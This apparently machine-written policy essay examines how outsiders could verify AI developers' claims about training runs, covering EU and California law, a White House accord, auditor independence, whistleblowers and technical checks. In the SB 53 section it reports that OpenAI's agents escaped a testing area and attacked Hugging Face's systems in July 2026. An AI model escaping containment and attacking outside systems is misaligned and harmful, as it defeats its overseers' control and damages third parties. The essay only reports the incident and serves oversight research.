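No government appears to have accepted international inspections of AI training. The United States and China have agreed only to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI-related incidents. They agreed to this during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

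An incident channel requires much less of governments than an inspection does. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides can set one up without strategic trust, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. But a channel has to work in a crisis, and in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Since each side decides what to report, the channel would also provide no evidence about a training run that either side wanted to hide.

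Neither China nor the United States rejects foreign inspectors on principle. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies, and suggests this as a precedent for AI. The precedent is limited because both countries, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and neither has to prove to the IAEA that it has no secret weapons programme.

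## What do legal duties and outside audits add to a developer's word?

Legal duties can add a penalty for lying and give an official the right to demand the records behind a claim. An outside audit can add someone who has read those records. Together they can make a developer's account of a declared training run much more believable, but they do little to reveal a run the developer never declared.

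| Arrangement | What companies must report | Who can demand evidence | What a false report can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training methods, data and compute, if the AI Office asks; a public summary of the training data | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents | The state's Attorney General, during an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation |
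| White House accord | Auditors' findings, to a committee of the company's own board | The accord names nobody | No stated penalty |
| US software attestation form (required 2024–2026) | Whether the supplier follows certain secure practices | The federal agency buying the software | Possible prosecution for a false statement |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Companies that offer these models in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must describe how they trained the model, where the data came from, how many FLOPs the training used and how long it took.

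Developers also have to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and the top 10% of the website domains they collected data from, ranked by amount of content. A company that used a million websites would name 100,000 of them, so the owner of a small site might never learn whether the site's pages were included.

If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

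The company does its own count, which must include the computation used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore honestly report 8×10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs for a run that took 1.04×10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold.

Developers of free, open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the data summary. This exemption is slightly circular, because a developer that claims its model was trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs does not have to keep the documentation that would support the claim. The AI Office can still ask the developer for information.

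The EU AI Act's main advantage over a signed statement is that it lets the AI Office investigate what a developer says. The Office can demand documents and explanations. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. The Act does not specifically mention re-running parts of the training, which would be the best test of whether the developer's account matches the actual training run.

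A company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information, even through negligence, risks a fine of up to €600 million if its turnover is €20 billion. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public record of one. Companies also have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes, the "digital omnibus", that would delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI but not these duties.

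### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They don't have to disclose their training data or the number of operations used.

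The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risks from a developer's models and, for large developers, about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A company that falsely claimed to have run a safety test required by its framework would probably break this rule. If it secretly trained on the questions of a mathematics test and advertised the score, it probably would not, although it might break consumer protection law.

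The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught in one violation, its expected penalty would be at most $100,000, compared with €60 million for the company in the EU example. A company preparing to sell shares may have more to fear from investors, who can sue over false statements in its prospectus.

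As in the EU, the developer's own compute count helps determine which rules apply under SB 53. Based on Anthropic's account of its training compute, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 may not qualify as frontier models, and outsiders have no good way to check.

The best-known test of California's powers so far concerns an accident, not a training claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing area and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the attack, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, now considers that omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The subpoena still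 shows that the state can demand a developer's internal records, which no customer could do.

California lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two later laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the laws set criteria for approving independent bodies that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

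New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI that cover safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. A new California bill, the proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to using AI to improve itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would also require independent checks of monthly safety reports. This would give legal force to something like Dean and Larsen's voluntary disclosure scheme, but auditors would have the same trouble classifying borderline work.

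### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement on what the president calls "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
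2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

Some of the companies that signed the accord were already doing parts of what it calls for, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

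Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). But the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). A company that broke its public promise might in principle face a complaint for deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission normally handles such complaints, but Trump did not list it among the agencies that would deal with bad actors (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

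The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to hold a first board review. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done. Even punishment after the fact is doubtful for false training claims. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company has a reason to investigate and sue. But there may be no obvious victim when a developer understates its training compute, so the false claim could easily go unnoticed.

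### A precedent from ordinary software

The US government has already tried relying on suppliers' statements about their own work. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to software from SolarWinds. The company had signed the updates and sent them to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The signatures were valid because the hackers had tampered with the software before the company signed it.

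President Biden issued an order on software security in 2021. From 2024, agencies had to collect a form in which suppliers of much of their software attested that they followed certain practices, such as building it in a secure environment, tracking where its components came from and checking for vulnerabilities. The government could prosecute a supplier that knowingly lied. Suppliers could use an approved outside assessor instead of attesting themselves.

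By January 2025, the White House had concluded that signed promises were not enough. In a second order, Biden noted that some suppliers committed to good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. His plan would have moved the system much closer to verification by requiring suppliers to submit evidence with the form, and officials to check a sample and refer false attestations to the Attorney General.

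Trump removed these additions in June 2025, before they could be tested. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement to collect the forms, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", though agencies may still use them. There seems to be no published study of whether the form made software safer, so the repeal does not show that attestation is useless. But the government found that a supplier could sign the form and still neglect its security. AI training claims would be harder to check, because a buyer can scan a program for known flaws but cannot scan a model to find out which data its developer left off the list.

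### What can an auditor see?

Suppose a developer claims that training a model took 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs and never included a certain test's questions. Someone who downloads the weights can run the test and look for signs of memorisation, but can't do much more. An auditor with full access could search the training data for the questions, compare the FLOP count with the job logs and electricity bills, and re-run a few segments of training between checkpoints. The auditor could also ask the engineers whether there had been earlier runs, and compare their answers.

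Internal messages can be especially revealing. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had seen company emails. An auditor with the right to read such emails might have found these concerns in time for OpenAI to act on them.

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor agrees to examine. The White House accord covers whether a company's safety controls work, and California's definition also concerns internal controls. An auditor could find that a company has a sensible procedure for recording its training data, and that staff usually follow it, without checking whether a particular record is true. To show that a record matches the actual training run, the audit would have to include recomputation or similar tests of the training transcript.

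The auditor would also need to check the files against commitments published during training. Otherwise, the developer might prepare a tidier version of the run for the audit. Technical methods and legal access are therefore most useful together.

### Does it matter who pays?

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since it might lose the next contract after a harsh report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this could happen under the White House accord, which does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

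Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so it could benefit from stricter qualifications. But the concern is reasonable, and another professional auditor shares it. That auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules are also needed to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Good experimental evidence for this concern comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced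 their pollution.

In the experiment, auditors whom the factories chose and paid were often unreliable, but new rules made auditors from the same profession much more honest. Several rules changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Repeat checks would also be harder for AI, because a second auditor can check a finished training run only if the developer kept the original records, whereas an inspector can return to a chimney and take another sample.

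Financial auditing offers a compromise. American companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but after the Enron scandal, Congress barred those firms from selling many other services to the same clients and created a regulator to inspect their work. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors of AI companies to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. That would address one of the accord's main weaknesses, which is that a company's board can currently keep a damaging report private.

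Liability can help too, if it applies to auditors as well as developers and the penalties are large enough. But nobody can punish a false report until someone discovers it. So the right to see records, and a second inspector to check some of the first one's work, seem more important than a higher maximum fine. An auditor hired under the accord as it stands would add something to a developer's word, but outsiders would have little basis for judging how much.

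### Who would report an undeclared run?

Auditors usually begin with what the company shows them, and most of the legal duties concern released models. The EU's rules generally do not apply to a model that a company never puts on the market and uses only for minor internal purposes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally, but not to list every training run.

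An earlier US rule came closer to covering undeclared runs. Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The government could have compared the declared runs with the declared chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

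Without such a rule, an employee may be the most likely source of information about a secret training run. SB 53 bans large developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires an anonymous internal channel for those reports. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The law's special protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips, or an outside contractor, might know about a secret run and not qualify. General whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a secret run may not break any law.

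The size of the protected group could matter a lot. In the earlier example, 200 people who each had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project gave an 87% chance of at least one report in a year. If only 20 of them had legal protection, and fear of dismissal cut each of the others' chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 32%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters that a law protecting only safety staff could leave most of the people who would know about a secret project unprotected.

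The EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect a wider group, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports.

Money may persuade some people to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of what the government recovers. In 2025, the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented the security of equipment it sold to federal agencies. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. A similar claim against an AI developer would be possible only if the developer had sold something to the government and made a false statement connected with the sale.

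All these protections depend on a government that wants to hear about violations. If the state itself ordered a secret training run, its courts would be unlikely to protect an employee who reported it to foreign inspectors.

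## Which guarantees survive without inspection powers?

Without inspectors, a developer can still give strong assurance of integrity and time order, and partial assurance of correspondence and compliance for the runs it declares. It cannot show completeness. The table compares a release that the developer has only signed, a release that outsiders have recorded or partly recomputed, and a treaty that lets inspectors into data centres.

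| Guarantee | Signed release | Release with an outside witness or recomputation | Treaty with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The files are the ones the developer signed, if its key is safe | The witness's records are also unaltered, if its key is safe too | Declarations and chip logs are unaltered, if the chips' keys are safe |
| Time order | The statement existed by the date in the log, if the log is independent | The data list and checkpoints date from the run, if the developer committed to them as it went | The logs predate the inspection, if the firmware is honest |
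| Correspondence | Nothing beyond the developer's word | Most of the declared training produced these weights, if the developer could not predict the samples | The declared run produced the logged weights, if a state cannot forge a transcript that passes |
| Compliance | Only rules that anyone can test on the model itself | The declared run kept to the rule, if the transcript is genuine | Declared runs kept to the rule, if both sides trust the computer that checks |
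| Completeness | Nothing | Nothing beyond the computers the witness watched | No large undeclared run took place, if few chips are missing from the register |

### What carries over, and why

Integrity can be checked without inspectors, because changing a file changes its hash no matter who changes it. It may even be easier to provide outside a treaty. A developer that attests voluntarily has every reason to guard its own signing key, whereas a treaty relies partly on keys inside chips that the prover owns and might want to break into.

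Proving that a developer committed to a list of training data before a run also requires an independent log. Even with a log, the developer could commit to ten different lists and later reveal whichever looked best. It must therefore announce which run each commitment is for when it makes the commitment.

Correspondence between a model and its claimed training history can still be checked in part, and an open-weight release has one advantage over a treaty, because everyone has all the final weights. Under Shavit's scheme, the verifier starts with the hash of one chip's shard and never sees the rest of the model. A forger could try to invent a history for a different model that contains the same shard, though Shavit expects this to be about as hard as other forgeries. With an open release, a false history has to end at the released weights. Outsiders can also compare those weights with other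 models' weights, and try again when better tests appear.

Outsiders can do even more if the developer publishes its data and settings. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a fully public model from the Allen Institute for AI. They reconstructed the order of the data from the published seed, then replaced about 0.2% of the data to see what traces individual documents leave. Their experiment shows that a good public record lets outsiders repeat a substantial part of a run, although they were not checking the institute's account.

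The compliance guarantee survives without inspection powers for rules about the declared run. Checking some of these rules doesn't require a transcript, since anyone can count an open model's weights or repeat a test on it. With a closed model, outsiders may have only the developer's own results, which Scher and Thiergart say provide very little confidence by themselves. Verifying a promise such as "we trained nothing larger this year" requires completeness as well, because the promise also covers runs the developer didn't declare.

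Without inspection powers, there is no guarantee that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. Shavit acknowledges that publishing hashed transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models. The traffic records proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would not prove this either, because they cover only a known data centre.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest an indirect argument that a company has no hidden training runs. If observers can match every model the company has published to a verified run, none of those models came from a hidden one. They reason that companies would be unlikely to train a leading model they could never release, because training one is so expensive. This argument is fairly weak, because an unreleased model can still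 be worth the expense. It could do research inside the company or produce training data for a smaller model that the company does release.

### How a company's lies differ from a state's

A state can usually spend more on a lie than a company can, and has more reason to. Shavit allows for a state that pays twice, once for the forbidden run and again for a false record of it. This would be pointless for most companies. Repeating all of DeepSeek-V3's training would cost about $5.6 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. A company that wanted to hide its use of pirated books could spend that money on retraining without them, which would make its claim true, though the model might be slightly worse. A state can't do the same, because it wants the forbidden model itself.

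A check that makes forgery as expensive as training is enough to stop most companies from faking a whole run. It is much less effective against small lies, such as hiding that certain books were used in training, because the company has the true record and altering the few segments that contained those books might cost very little.

States also have more control over the hardware than AI companies do. A government can take its own chips apart in a laboratory and order a domestic chipmaker to build in a weakness. A company that rents chips cannot take them apart, and few AI companies could have a weakness built in. Google is an exception because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud. If it trained a model there, the developer's statement, the chip's signature and the cloud provider's report would all come from Google. A company might also be acting for its government, in which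 case a rival state should plan for the company to have a state's resources.

Under a treaty, the main worry is that a state will hide an entire training run. When a developer releases a model, everyone knows the run took place, but the developer may have hidden some of the data or understated the compute.

Hidden data can be harder to find than a hidden run. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for a month, whereas a book fits easily into one segment of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes methods meant to verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with very little computation. People who want to know whether a model was trained on a particular book may therefore need a stronger guarantee than a treaty inspector would.

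Some developers might exaggerate what they trained on, for example by claiming to have used safety data that they left out. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests are well suited to detecting this, because the verifier has the declared data. A developer could also replace some of the declared data with secret data, so that the amount of training looked right. The tests might then detect that the declared data was missing.

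These differences determine which treaty safeguards a volunteer's audience can do without:

| Treaty safeguard | Does a volunteer's audience need it? |
|---|---|
| Inspecting chips for physical tampering | Usually not, because few companies would attack their chips to support a claim about a release |
| Searching chips for the maker's backdoors | Usually not, unless the developer designs its own chips |
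| A cluster that both sides control | Not if the data is public or everyone accepts the same auditor |
| A world register of chips | Not for a claim about one run, but yes for a claim about everything the company trained |
| Commitments made before and during the run | Yes, because otherwise the developer can tidy the record afterwards |
| Samples that the prover cannot predict | Yes, because otherwise the developer can falsify the parts nobody will check |

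Developers who attest voluntarily can skip some of the safeguards that are hardest to build. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature, but rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now. These records already show chip type and hours used, though only for chips rented from that provider.

### What coercion adds

A verifier with legal powers can choose what to check. If a company picks which of its ten training runs to show an auditor, it can leave out the one in which it broke its promise. An auditor who picks three of the ten at random has a 30% chance of including that run. A company that volunteers for an audit can give up some of this control by letting a public random number determine which runs or segments are checked, but a random draw cannot pick a run that the company left off the list.

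Inspectors can also arrive at short notice. A developer given a month's warning could alter its files, but the changes would be detectable if it had committed to those files during training. Commitments can therefore replace surprise inspections of records, but not of buildings, because a company could move its servers out before a scheduled visit.

The power to treat refusal as evidence may matter even more. Customers learn little when a company declines an audit, because honest companies also decline to protect their trade secrets. Suppose 10% of companies are hiding something and all of them refuse, along with 70% of the honest ones. Then about 14% of the companies that refuse are hiding something. If a treaty obliged everyone to cooperate, perhaps only 2% of honest parties would refuse, and about 85% of those refusing would be hiding something.

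### Can a volunteer bind itself?

A company can give up some of its right to refuse by signing a contract with an auditor or a large customer. The contract could let the auditor choose the samples, enter named data centres at a day's notice and publicly report any refusal. The company could also pay a deposit that it would lose if it refused. However, it might still refuse if it valued a secret more than the deposit, and the auditor would have no right to enter a site the contract did not cover.

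Funders can also make scrutiny a condition of support, as South Korea's government did in a competition to build national AI models. The rules required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, the head of another AI company accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from a Chinese one, because some of the two models' weights were 96.8% similar. Upstage presented its training records in public on 2 January, and the accuser apologised on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Digital Today reported that the records included logs and checkpoints, and that about 70 people from industry and government attended.

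The model from another team, Naver Cloud, processed images with a component whose weights were 99.51% similar to those of one from Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver admitted using Alibaba's component (Lee, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, 2026). The government disqualified Naver for not training the model from newly initialised weights (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Ten outside specialists had also reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs.

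The teams entered voluntarily, but a team that kept its records secret would have risked losing its place. This arrangement is weaker than a treaty inspection, partly because logs a company presents are less convincing than segments that outsiders choose and re-run. But it shows that a funder can penalise refusal without the power to enter a data centre.

Hardware could make some promises harder to break. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could use guarantee processors to make temporary binding commitments. For example, a company might set its chips to block training runs above a certain size for six months. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to other chips.

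### One release with three claims

Suppose a company publishes Heron, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights. It says it trained Heron from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, used no copyrighted books and stayed under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. The company rented its chips, committed to its records during the run and published the checkpoints. It keeps the training data private but lets an auditor read it.

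| Claim | Strongest available check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Regenerate the starting weights from the seed, re-run sampled segments, and compare Heron with other open models | An unreleased ancestor whose weights entered in a segment nobody re-ran |
| No copyrighted books | Search the declared data for named titles, re-run sampled segments, and test the weights for traces | A few books in a few segments, or titles missing from the list |
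| Under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs | Count Heron's weights, check the number of tokens by recomputation, and compare both with the cloud provider's records | Failed runs, or work on chips the provider cannot see |

The Korean accusations show why outsiders should be careful when comparing weights to check whether a model was trained from scratch. A similarity of 96.8% was a false alarm, while one of 99.51% came from real reuse. Upstage's chief executive argued that the type of weights compared in the first case would look alike in any two models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a sounder method, which calculates how unlikely the similarity would be if the two models had started from separate random weights. The method can also identify borrowed parts, such as those in Llama 3.2-3B that came from Llama 3.1-8B.

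That method needs both models' weights, so it cannot identify an ancestor that nobody outside the company has seen. If another company suspected that Heron was derived from its model, it could instead use the test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to check Heron's text for traces of the order of that model's training data.

The claim that a model was trained on no copyrighted books is the hardest to check, partly because "copyrighted books" is not a definite list. If the company names the titles it excluded, the auditor can search for them in the declared data. But to find books the company left out of its declaration, someone has to re-run the right segments of training or find traces of the books in the weights.

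A document that appears only once in training is hard to detect afterwards. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents into OLMo 2's training once each, then compared the result with a model whose training data was otherwise the same. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, their basic test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The best version caught 31.4%, but outsiders would not normally have such a closely matched model to compare with.

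Collections are much easier to detect. Testing 13 inserted documents together against 13 similar unused ones gave an 80% chance of detecting the collection. Comparing the model with an independent run of the same recipe required 14 pairs, while comparing it with only a checkpoint from before the documents went in required 87. Heron's published checkpoints would therefore help an outsider, though a second run of the same recipe would help more. The documents were mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and the model was small, so the numbers could be quite different for books and a larger model.

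*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for evidence that a model was not trained on a dataset. Two models that were not trained on a set of documents tend to rank the documents similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training one of the models on them makes the rankings less similar. For one set of Wikipedia articles, the correlation between a small model's ranking and a larger one's was 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a version of the small model that had been trained on the articles.

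The full test correctly ruled out training on each dataset it was tried on, and it can work with as few as 100 documents. But it requires a named dataset and a comparison model that has certainly not been trained on it. For famous novels, such a model may be hard to find. The test also assesses the dataset as a whole, so it could miss training on a few books from a long list.

An outsider could also ask Heron to complete passages from books, but the results could mislead about which books were in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports failing to extract any text from many books that Meta's Llama models had trained on. Conversely, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from the training data and retrained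 a model from scratch. The retrained model could still complete 40% of the removed passages word for word.

An open release makes it easier to check the claim that the company trained Heron with under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, because the company cannot lie about the number of weights. By the standard formula, training 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7×10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. To reach the limit, the company would have had to use about 56 trillion tokens and hide more than 40 trillion of them. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, this would take 8.1 million chip-hours instead of 2.2 million, so the lie should show up in the cloud provider's records unless the company did the extra work elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the company did not make Heron by cutting down a larger model, which is how Meta made Llama 3.2-3B.

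### The undeclared teacher

Readers could still get the wrong idea of where Heron's abilities came from, even if all three claims were true. Suppose the company secretly trained a much larger model with 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, using thousands of copyrighted books, and then had this "teacher" model write 1 trillion of Heron's 15 trillion training tokens. Heron still started from random weights, and none of the books appears in its data. If the teacher used 200 billion weights for each token, writing the text took about 4×10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, which brings Heron's total to only 3.1×10<sup>24</sup>.

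Re-running Heron's training would not expose the teacher model, because training on the text did produce the declared weights. An auditor might recognise some of the data as machine-written without knowing which model wrote it.

Researchers can sometimes identify a teacher they already suspect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, fine-tuned 19 models on the output of known teachers, then tried to identify each model's teacher from four candidates. Measuring how well the final model predicted each candidate's output worked no better than guessing, but measuring its improvement over an earlier checkpoint identified the teacher every time. The tests covered models with one teacher, used in the last stage of training. Heron's checkpoints would help with this kind of comparison, but outsiders cannot test for a teacher they don't know about.

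The owner of a teacher model can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the model's output. In one experiment, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found the watermark in about 80% of texts from models trained on a watermarked teacher's output, compared with just over 1% of texts from models trained on unmarked output. This could help a company whose model a competitor had copied, but it would not help the public find a teacher that belonged to Heron's own developer, because that developer would have no reason to mark the teacher's output or reveal the pattern.

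Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used such methods to avoid compute thresholds. Treaty inspectors could look directly for the teacher model's training run. At DeepSeek's speed, the run would occupy about 56,000 H100s for a month, so a good register and regular chip inspections would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

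### Does voluntary practice help or hinder treaties?

Shavit thinks companies should publish hashed transcripts anyway, because this would show that the method works and build support for a common standard. Aarne and Petrie imagine companies proving certain facts about each new model when they release it. If competitors could see each other following the same norms, they would feel less pressure to cut corners, and governments could later turn the practice into a formal agreement. Companies with few suitable chips could start by proving only the results of their final safety tests.

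Voluntary schemes would also let engineers find mistakes before states depended on the technology. Baker and colleagues list company pilots and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems among the work still needed. Since secure chips would take a long time, this is a strong argument for starting early. Dong similarly argues that rivals should build the technical means of verification instead of waiting for political trust.

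The main worry is that when a company advertises a "verified" model, politicians and customers may assume that someone has checked the whole company, when an auditor has checked only one run. A company might also cite its certificate to argue against stricter laws. Dong says that verification must be continuous rather than a one-off certificate.

Governments might also adopt commercial security hardware for a treaty just because companies already use it. Aarne and Petrie warn that such hardware is often not secure enough, because chipmakers rush to release new hardware and buyers are poorly equipped to judge its security.

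On balance, voluntary practice probably helps, provided that each certificate states which guarantee it offers and which computers it covers. As more honest companies open their records, refusing becomes more suspicious, even without a treaty. But publishing transcripts doesn't give anyone practice in finding undeclared chips or runs, the task for which treaties most need inspectors. Shavit also suggests that companies, nonprofits and governments rehearse physical chip inspections together. Inspectors could, for example, check chips they pick at random from a company's full inventory.
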